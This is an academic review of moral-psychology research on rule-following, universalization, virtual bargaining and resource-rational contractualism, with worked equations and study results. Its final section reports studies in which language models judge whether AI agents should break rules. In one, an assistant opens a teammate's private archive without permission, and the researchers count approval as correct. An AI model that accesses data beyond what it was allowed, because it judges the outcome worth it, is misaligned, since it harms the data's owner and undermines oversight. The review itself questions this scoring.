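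The results also leave open how people evaluate the imagined world. Kwon and colleagues got the best fit by adding up everyone's gains and losses, but counting only the losses fit almost as well (0.886 against 0.891). The difference matters for virtual bargaining because people who stand to lose could refuse an agreement even if it raises the total.

Universalization helped predict the judgments of 64% of participants, far more than the 27% whose answers varied in the fishing study, though the two studies used different tests. Every participant accepted leaving the line on at least one map, whereas most people in the main blue house experiment rejected every offer.

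On the same map, people's ratings of what would happen if everyone left depended on how well things had gone when one character did. They may have been partly generalizing from what they had just watched rather than simulating the whole scene. A follow-up, *How do People Universalize?*, compares simulations that vary in whether the characters plan with quick heuristics or a more thorough search, and in how much they anticipate one another's moves.

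### Letting others in and being let in

White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, come closer to modelling a negotiation. They ask when self-interested people would agree to let someone cut. In a single encounter, a person with time to spare gains nothing by giving way. But people who queue repeatedly can let someone in today and expect the same treatment when they are in a hurry themselves. Allon and Hanany worked out in 2012 when this arrangement is an equilibrium, so that nobody does better by abandoning it:

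δ/(1−δ) ≥ [cL/(cH−cL)] × [1/(α(1−α))]

Here cL is the cost of waiting for someone with time to spare, cH is the cost for someone in a hurry, and α is the share of people in a hurry. Patience, δ, is how much a person values the next occasion compared with this one. This form of the condition assumes that everyone takes the same time to serve.

The condition compares a sacrifice now with gains later. Suppose two people keep meeting in a queue, and the first loses cL by giving way to the second today. On any later occasion, there is a chance of α(1−α) that the first person is in a hurry and the second isn't, in which case the first gains cH. There is an equal chance of the reverse, in which case the first loses cL. Each later occasion is therefore worth α(1−α)(cH−cL) to the first person on average. If the next occasion counts for δ, the one after for δ², and so on, all future occasions together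 count for δ/(1−δ). Giving way is worthwhile if the average value of an occasion, multiplied by δ/(1−δ), is at least cL, and rearranging gives the formula.

Suppose cL is 1, cH is 5 and half the people are in a hurry, so α is 0.5. The right side is then ¼ × 4 = 1, so patience must be at least 0.5. If cH is only 2, people gain less from being let in, so they have to care more about the future. The right side rises to 4, and patience must be at least 0.8.

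The arrangement is easiest to sustain when half the people are in a hurry. People with time to spare keep having to give way if almost everyone else is in a hurry, and rarely get the favour back if almost nobody is. With cH at 5, the patience needed rises from 0.5 when α is 0.5 to about 0.74 when α is 0.1.

To test whether moral judgments follow this condition, White and colleagues showed adults stories about children lining up for a snack. In one, a girl who already has her snack wants to go to the front for a napkin. Participants said whether this was OK, how bad it would be for her if she couldn't cut, and how often such a situation occurs. The researchers used the last two answers to estimate cH and α, and set cL at 1. They chose the value for patience that made the model fit best, rather than measuring it. Their measure of "equilibrium strength" is the left side of the condition minus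 the right.

They also added a simple rule about the purpose of a queue: "if you pay the cost of waiting in line, you should get the reward". A child who cuts in line for a snack breaks this rule by getting the reward without waiting, but a child who cuts for a napkin does not.

The first study had 48 participants after exclusions. The researchers compared models using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that falls with closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Equilibrium strength alone scored 0.9, the rule about the queue's purpose scored −12.5, and the two together scored −21.2. Each part therefore improves the model, but the rule alone does much better than equilibrium strength alone.

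The second study had 200 participants after exclusions and varied how much each child had already waited and received. One boy had waited his full turn but found half his cookies crushed, so letting him go back to the front would serve the queue's purpose. A model that included the difference between a child's wait and reward fit better, scoring −16.0 against −1.4 for the first study's combined model. Participants therefore responded to how much a child was owed, as well as to whether the child wanted a snack. But the researchers did not test the refined rule on its own, so the study doesn't show how well it would do without the ratings of urgency and frequency that go into equilibrium strength.

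### Does an equilibrium mean that people bargain?

White and colleagues argue that self-interested people would agree to an arrangement for letting others cut in line if it is an equilibrium, because it would make everyone better off in the long run. They suggest that participants may have reached their judgments by simulating a negotiation over such an arrangement. They also say that universalization could be involved, because people could simply imagine a world in which everyone with the same reason felt free to cut.

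A repeated game can have several equilibria, and strict first come, first served is also an equilibrium here. If nobody else ever lets anyone cut, a person has no reason to start. Misyak and Chater proposed virtual bargaining to explain how people choose among equilibria. Showing that one equilibrium allows cutting doesn't establish that people chose it through virtual bargaining.

The main models' predictions correlate above 0.9 with average judgments, but the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same stories. BIC penalizes extra parameters, but it doesn't measure how well a model would predict judgments about new stories. A plain regression with the same variables but without the equilibrium formula also did fairly well, scoring −16.1 in the first study and −10.5 in the second. Adding the formula improved the score by only about five points in each study.

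The model also assumes that everyone judges the same way, and treats differences between people as noise. White and colleagues think people are unlikely to all judge the same way, since their participants differed a lot. The average judgment could fit the model even if some people always enforced the queue, others considered only how urgent the child's need was, and nobody imagined a negotiation.

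A study could help separate these explanations by keeping a child's need the same and changing only how common it is. For a child whose need is as urgent as the scale allows (cH = 7), the equilibrium would require patience of only 0.4 if half the children had the same need, but about 0.89 if one in fifty did, because the others would seldom need the favour themselves. The equilibrium model therefore predicts less approval for the rare request. Universalization predicts more approval, since letting one child in fifty cut would barely slow the queue. Someone who considers only the effects of this one act should ignore how common the need is.

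## How people choose between following a rule and bargaining

A rule saves effort only if people don't keep checking whether to follow it. An employee who imagined negotiating with the supervisor before every Friday deadline, in case lateness would be fine that week, would save no thought by having the rule. But an employee who never checked would walk away from a disaster to send a report on time. Virtual bargaining explains what people might do once they suspect that a rule has failed, but not what makes them suspect it.

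In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) propose that people think harder about a moral question only when a better answer is likely to be worth the extra work. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time, information and mental effort.

### Cheaper substitutes for a negotiation

In this theory, the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests is a real negotiation among everyone affected. People can rarely hold one, so they save effort in two ways. They can change how they reach an agreement, by imagining the negotiation or recalling the result of an earlier one. They can also change what the agreement covers. Rather than agree on a single act, they can agree on how much weight each person's welfare should get, or on a general rule, and reuse the answer later.

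Combining these options gives nine methods. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe them roughly as follows:

| | A single act | Weights on people's welfare | A general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bargaining | A citizens' assembly discusses a particular case | A public health body negotiates how to divide limited resources | A legislature negotiates a law |
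| Simulated bargaining | Virtual bargaining | Working out how much an act would seem to value another person's welfare | Universalization |
| Remembered bargaining | Copying the answer to a similar case | Cost-benefit reasoning with weights settled earlier | Following a familiar rule |

Negotiating over a single act takes the most effort, and following a familiar rule takes the least. The table therefore lists both rule-based and outcome-based thinking as approximations of agreement. A rule stores what people would agree to in ordinary cases, and cost-benefit reasoning often reaches nearly the same answer as bargaining would, with less effort.

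But the approximation can be poor. Levine and colleagues imagine two people dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to get nothing. An even split scores highest on Nash's measure, although it totals only $15. Adjusting the weights doesn't fully solve the problem. If the first person's dollars count double, every division gets the same score, so the even split is only tied for best.

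Because a rule stands in for an agreement, people can also revise it when circumstances change. Levine, Franklin and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10pm. If everyone who would hear a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it, enforcing the ban would protect nobody.

Resource-rational contractualism differs from the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which Joshua Greene, Cushman and other psychologists developed. According to the dual-process theory, people follow moral rules through fast intuition and weigh consequences through slow deliberation, and the two can conflict. Resource-rational contractualism adds a third kind of thinking, about agreements, and ties all three to one goal. It also separates the speed of moral thinking from its content. Someone can apply familiar welfare weights quickly, or work slowly through what would happen if everyone followed a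 new rule. Awad and colleagues call contractualism "a new kind of slow thinking" and expect universalization to be slow because it requires so much information.

The evidence for the dual-process account is mixed. Some experiments found that people under time pressure or other mental load weigh consequences less, while others found no effect or the opposite.

### Ten doors and ten patients

If people save the harder methods for cases that deserve them, they should set rules aside more readily when more is at stake. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Resource-rational moral judgment* with 200 people, 50 in each of four groups.

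Two groups read that a stranger offers Hank money to paint the front doors of ten neighbours blue. The offer was $50,000 for one group and $5 million for the other, both far more than people typically demand for a painted door. The other two groups read about a doctor with ten patients waiting in line. The patients' symptoms ranged from low to medium severity in one version and from medium to high in the other. The first patient in line was never the sickest, and the gap in severity between that patient and the sickest was the same in both versions.

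Participants rated how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and to break it, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable):

| Action | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hank turns the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Hank paints the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| The doctor treats the first patient in line first | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| The doctor treats someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |

All four differences are in the predicted direction and statistically significant, though the drop for turning the stranger away is barely significant (p = .04, one-sided test). Higher stakes reversed the order of preference for the doctor but not for Hank. Even at $5 million, participants rated turning the stranger away as more acceptable than painting the doors.

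### A new method or a bigger benefit?

These ratings don't show that anyone changed methods, because a person who always bargains would also approve more of the larger offer, which leaves more money to share. This effect could be large. Under the 2018 formula for the blue house, with the same illustrative values as before (β = 1 and γ = 0.1) and ten neighbours who would together demand $10,000, the chance of approval rises from about 0.62 at $50,000 to 0.98 at $5 million with no change of method.

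The medical case controls for this better, since the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest stays the same. But equal gaps needn't mean equal harm. Making a patient in danger of dying wait behind someone moderately ill may be much worse than making a moderately ill patient wait behind someone with a cold. So a doctor who always weighs consequences could be more willing to break the rule in the high-severity version.

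Threshold deontology, the view that a moral rule holds until following it would have bad enough consequences, also predicts the medical result, but it does not predict anything about mental effort.

The way participants divided Hank's money is more informative. When the offer was $5 million, their answers clustered around giving the neighbours about half in total. At $50,000 there was no such cluster, and more people chose small payments that would probably just cover the damage. Wu and colleagues take an even split as a sign of virtual bargaining, so these results suggest that more people were bargaining when the stakes were high.

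Two details complicate this reading. In the main blue house experiment, answers clustered at half for every cash offer, even $100, so small stakes didn't stop people from choosing an even split there. Half is also not the obvious result of a bargain among eleven people. If Hank needed all ten neighbours to agree and the damage were trivial, everyone would get an equal share under Nash's measure, and the neighbours would together receive about 91%. Half makes more sense if participants imagined ten separate deals, each between Hank and one neighbour.

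Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a judgment alone may not show how someone reached it, since a person can think hard and still decide to follow the rule. They suggest limiting participants' time or encouraging them to think for longer. If bargaining takes more effort than following a rule, a time limit should make people more likely to follow the rule, even when the offer stays the same.

### Only a third of people switch

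The average rise of 0.9 points for painting the doors could mean that everyone became slightly more approving, or that a third of people raised their ratings by 2.7 points and the rest didn't change theirs.

*Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that allows for such differences. The researchers gave participants a case that people could judge either by following a standard rule or by virtual bargaining. About a third of the participants switched as the theory predicts, following the rule when stakes were low and bargaining when they were high. Another third were best described as always following the rule, and the remaining third as always bargaining. A model in which people bargain at low stakes and follow the rule at high stakes did not fit the data.

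This is better evidence of switching than the averages, because the three groups should respond differently to a small but worthwhile deal. If Hank could earn $50 by doing $5 of damage, someone who always bargains should allow it. Someone who switches should not, because so little is at stake, but should allow a similar deal worth millions. A strict rule-follower should allow neither.

A person who always bargains could still look like someone who switches between bargaining and following the rule. They might think the neighbour would want at least a few hundred dollars for the annoyance of finding that Hank had acted without asking. They would then refuse the $50 deal because they expect the neighbour to demand more, not to save themselves the effort of thinking about it.

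The result also limits the theory, since two-thirds of participants used the same method whatever the stakes. They could also be resource-rational if bargaining takes a lot of effort for some people and almost none for others, but researchers would have to measure that effort separately.

People may instead learn from experience which method to trust. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* reports experiments in which people made decisions in moral dilemmas and then saw the consequences. In one experiment, 196 people were in a condition where cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, and 184 were in a condition where following rules succeeded. These outcomes influenced how much participants relied on each method. Someone who has made exceptions to rules and seen bad results might therefore keep to a rule even when much is at stake.

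### Objections to the theory

Several of the commentaries published with the Behavioral and Brain Sciences article in June 2026 dispute how people choose a method. One commentator argues that people first decide whether a rule governs the situation. If one does, they try to work out what the rule is, or might plausibly be, without asking what each person would prefer. For example, a driver in an unfamiliar country tries to find out which side of the road to use without considering what the oncoming driver wants.

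The commentator suggests that people look for a rule in two kinds of situation. The first is when failing to coordinate would have serious consequences, as in air-traffic control. The second is in public settings, where people know little about one another's preferences and others judge them by whether they visibly comply.

The first cue complicates the prediction that higher stakes favour bargaining. When the main danger is that people will fail to coordinate, higher stakes should make them follow the rule more strictly. Resource-rational contractualism can allow for this, because a bargain that the other driver doesn't know about benefits nobody. But the prediction must then be limited to cases where one person can safely depart from the rule alone.

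Other commentators point out that people often follow rules in life-and-death dilemmas, where the theory would predict the most careful calculation. They suggest that refusing to harm someone, even for a good end, shows others that a person is warm and trustworthy. Someone may therefore think at length and then decide to follow a rule for the sake of their reputation.

Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, doubts that the methods form such a clear hierarchy. He argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use, because "model-free" decisions, which rely on learned responses rather than simulating what will happen, have a lasting influence. The theory already considers other downsides of each method, such as the social downsides of asking for an exception. But if habits persist even when a person has the time and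 motive to think, weighing benefits against downsides won't fully explain the choice.

It is also unclear how the mind represents a contract. Two commentators argue that the theory needs a formal definition of a contract, partly so that researchers can predict when people will replace a list of special cases with a general rule. They propose that people represent contracts as something like computer programs that can handle uncertainty. An ordinary program would be too rigid. "Smart contracts", agreements written in code that runs automatically, have caused losses of millions of dollars in situations their programmers hadn't foreseen. Human agreements often leave room for judgment on purpose. For example, the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches without defining the word.

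Lloyd objects more broadly that the theory cannot easily explain moral judgments about animals and future generations, who cannot bargain with anyone alive today. If people condemn cruelty to animals without imagining what the animals would agree to, the rule against it may not be an approximation of an agreement. In a footnote, Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that many people believe those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights. They write that the theory is not meant to cover every part of moral thinking.

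We also can't tell which ideal people are approximating from the fact that they save effort. Someone whose ideal is the greatest total welfare would likewise rely on rules for routine matters and think harder when stakes are high. Wu and colleagues' medical case fits this description because the effortful method was weighing consequences. *What is Morality for?*, by Lieder, Cheung and Maier, compares contractualism with global consequentialism, which evaluates everything, including rules and ways of making decisions, by its consequences.

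In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and her co-authors group their replies into possible extensions of the theory, challenges to it and wider applications.

### Putting the choice into a formula

Levine, Franklin and colleagues offer one way to make the theory more precise. Their paper recommends that AI systems choose among methods as the theory describes, and it states the goal as a formula. The system should pick the method m that gives the largest expected value of

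[Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)] − C(m, x)

Here x is the arrangement the method leads to, such as Hank painting the house and sharing the money. Each Δu is how much one of the n affected people gains compared with having no agreement. C is the cost of using the method, including computation, storing a rule and asking people what they want. A method with a high C is worth using if its information raises the expected product of gains by more than C.

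Suppose following the rule takes no mental effort and leads to no deal, while imagining the bargain takes effort equivalent to 10 units of gain. If Hank and his neighbour would each gain 3 units from a deal, the product of their gains is 9, which is less than 10, so Hank should follow the rule. If each would gain 20 units, the product is 400, so he should bargain.

However, the formula's result depends on the units used, because it subtracts a cost from a product of gains. If the units were half as large, the gains of 3 would become 6 and the cost of 10 would become 20. The product would rise from 9 to 36, which is more than the cost, so Hank should now bargain even though his situation hasn't changed. Taking the square root of the product for two people, or the nth root for n people, would remove this problem. Levine, Franklin and colleagues present the formula as only one possible version,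 and say researchers still need to model the cost and accuracy of each method.

### Testing the methods on language models

Wu and colleagues also gave their stories to three language models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, without instructions on how to reason. GPT-4 rated treating someone other than the first patient as more acceptable when severity was high (4.8 against 3.4). But when it was asked whom the doctor should ideally treat first, its answer was always the first patient in line.

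Levine, Franklin and colleagues instead told models which method to use. They tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with four prompts:

- The minimal prompt asked only for a yes or no.
- The rule-based prompt told the model to identify the most obvious rules and apply them.
- The virtual bargaining prompt told it to list everyone affected and the possible actions, then simulate a negotiation among fully informed people.
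- The resource-rational prompt told it to choose between the other two methods. It should bargain if the situation was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise apply a rule.

The last prompt offers a practical solution to the problem of checking every rule, because a model can detect that a case is strange and important without first working out what everyone would agree to.

The researchers developed the prompts on 130 cases based on the blue house, then tested them on 240 cases about AI agents. In the 120 "hard" cases, breaking a rule would do minor harm and benefit everyone. In one, a project assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, a teammate who can't be reached. Without it, the team could lose a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security. In the 120 "easy" cases, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit to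 one person. For example, an assistant could open a colleague's confidential file of patients' genetic data to find a date for a footnote.

With all four prompts, models were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard cases, they did badly with the rule-based prompt and were nearly perfect with the virtual bargaining prompt, but bargaining used the most tokens (the units of text that models produce and users pay for). The resource-rational prompt fell in between. With it, models mostly applied rules to the easy cases and bargained more often on the hard ones, which kept accuracy high with fewer tokens than the bargaining prompt. With the minimal prompt, models used very few tokens and were reasonably accurate, though less so on the hard cases. Resource-rational prompting helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

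"Accuracy" here means agreement with answers the researchers wrote, based on what would benefit everyone. The virtual bargaining prompt told models to treat the result of the negotiation as the moral answer and to ignore earlier assumptions about rights. A high score therefore shows that models can follow the method, not that the method gives the right answer. The researchers' answer was yes in every hard case and no in every easy one, so a model could also get a perfect score just by noticing whether the benefits were large and the harm small.

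The stories also make the bargain easy to predict. The archive story includes the fact that Chloe wants the project to succeed, which a real assistant would have to guess. The bargaining prompt told models to assume that their decision wouldn't necessarily set a precedent, which removes one of the main reasons for having a rule. Chloe might agree to a single search of her archive and still object to an assistant that searches private archives whenever it predicts their owners would agree.
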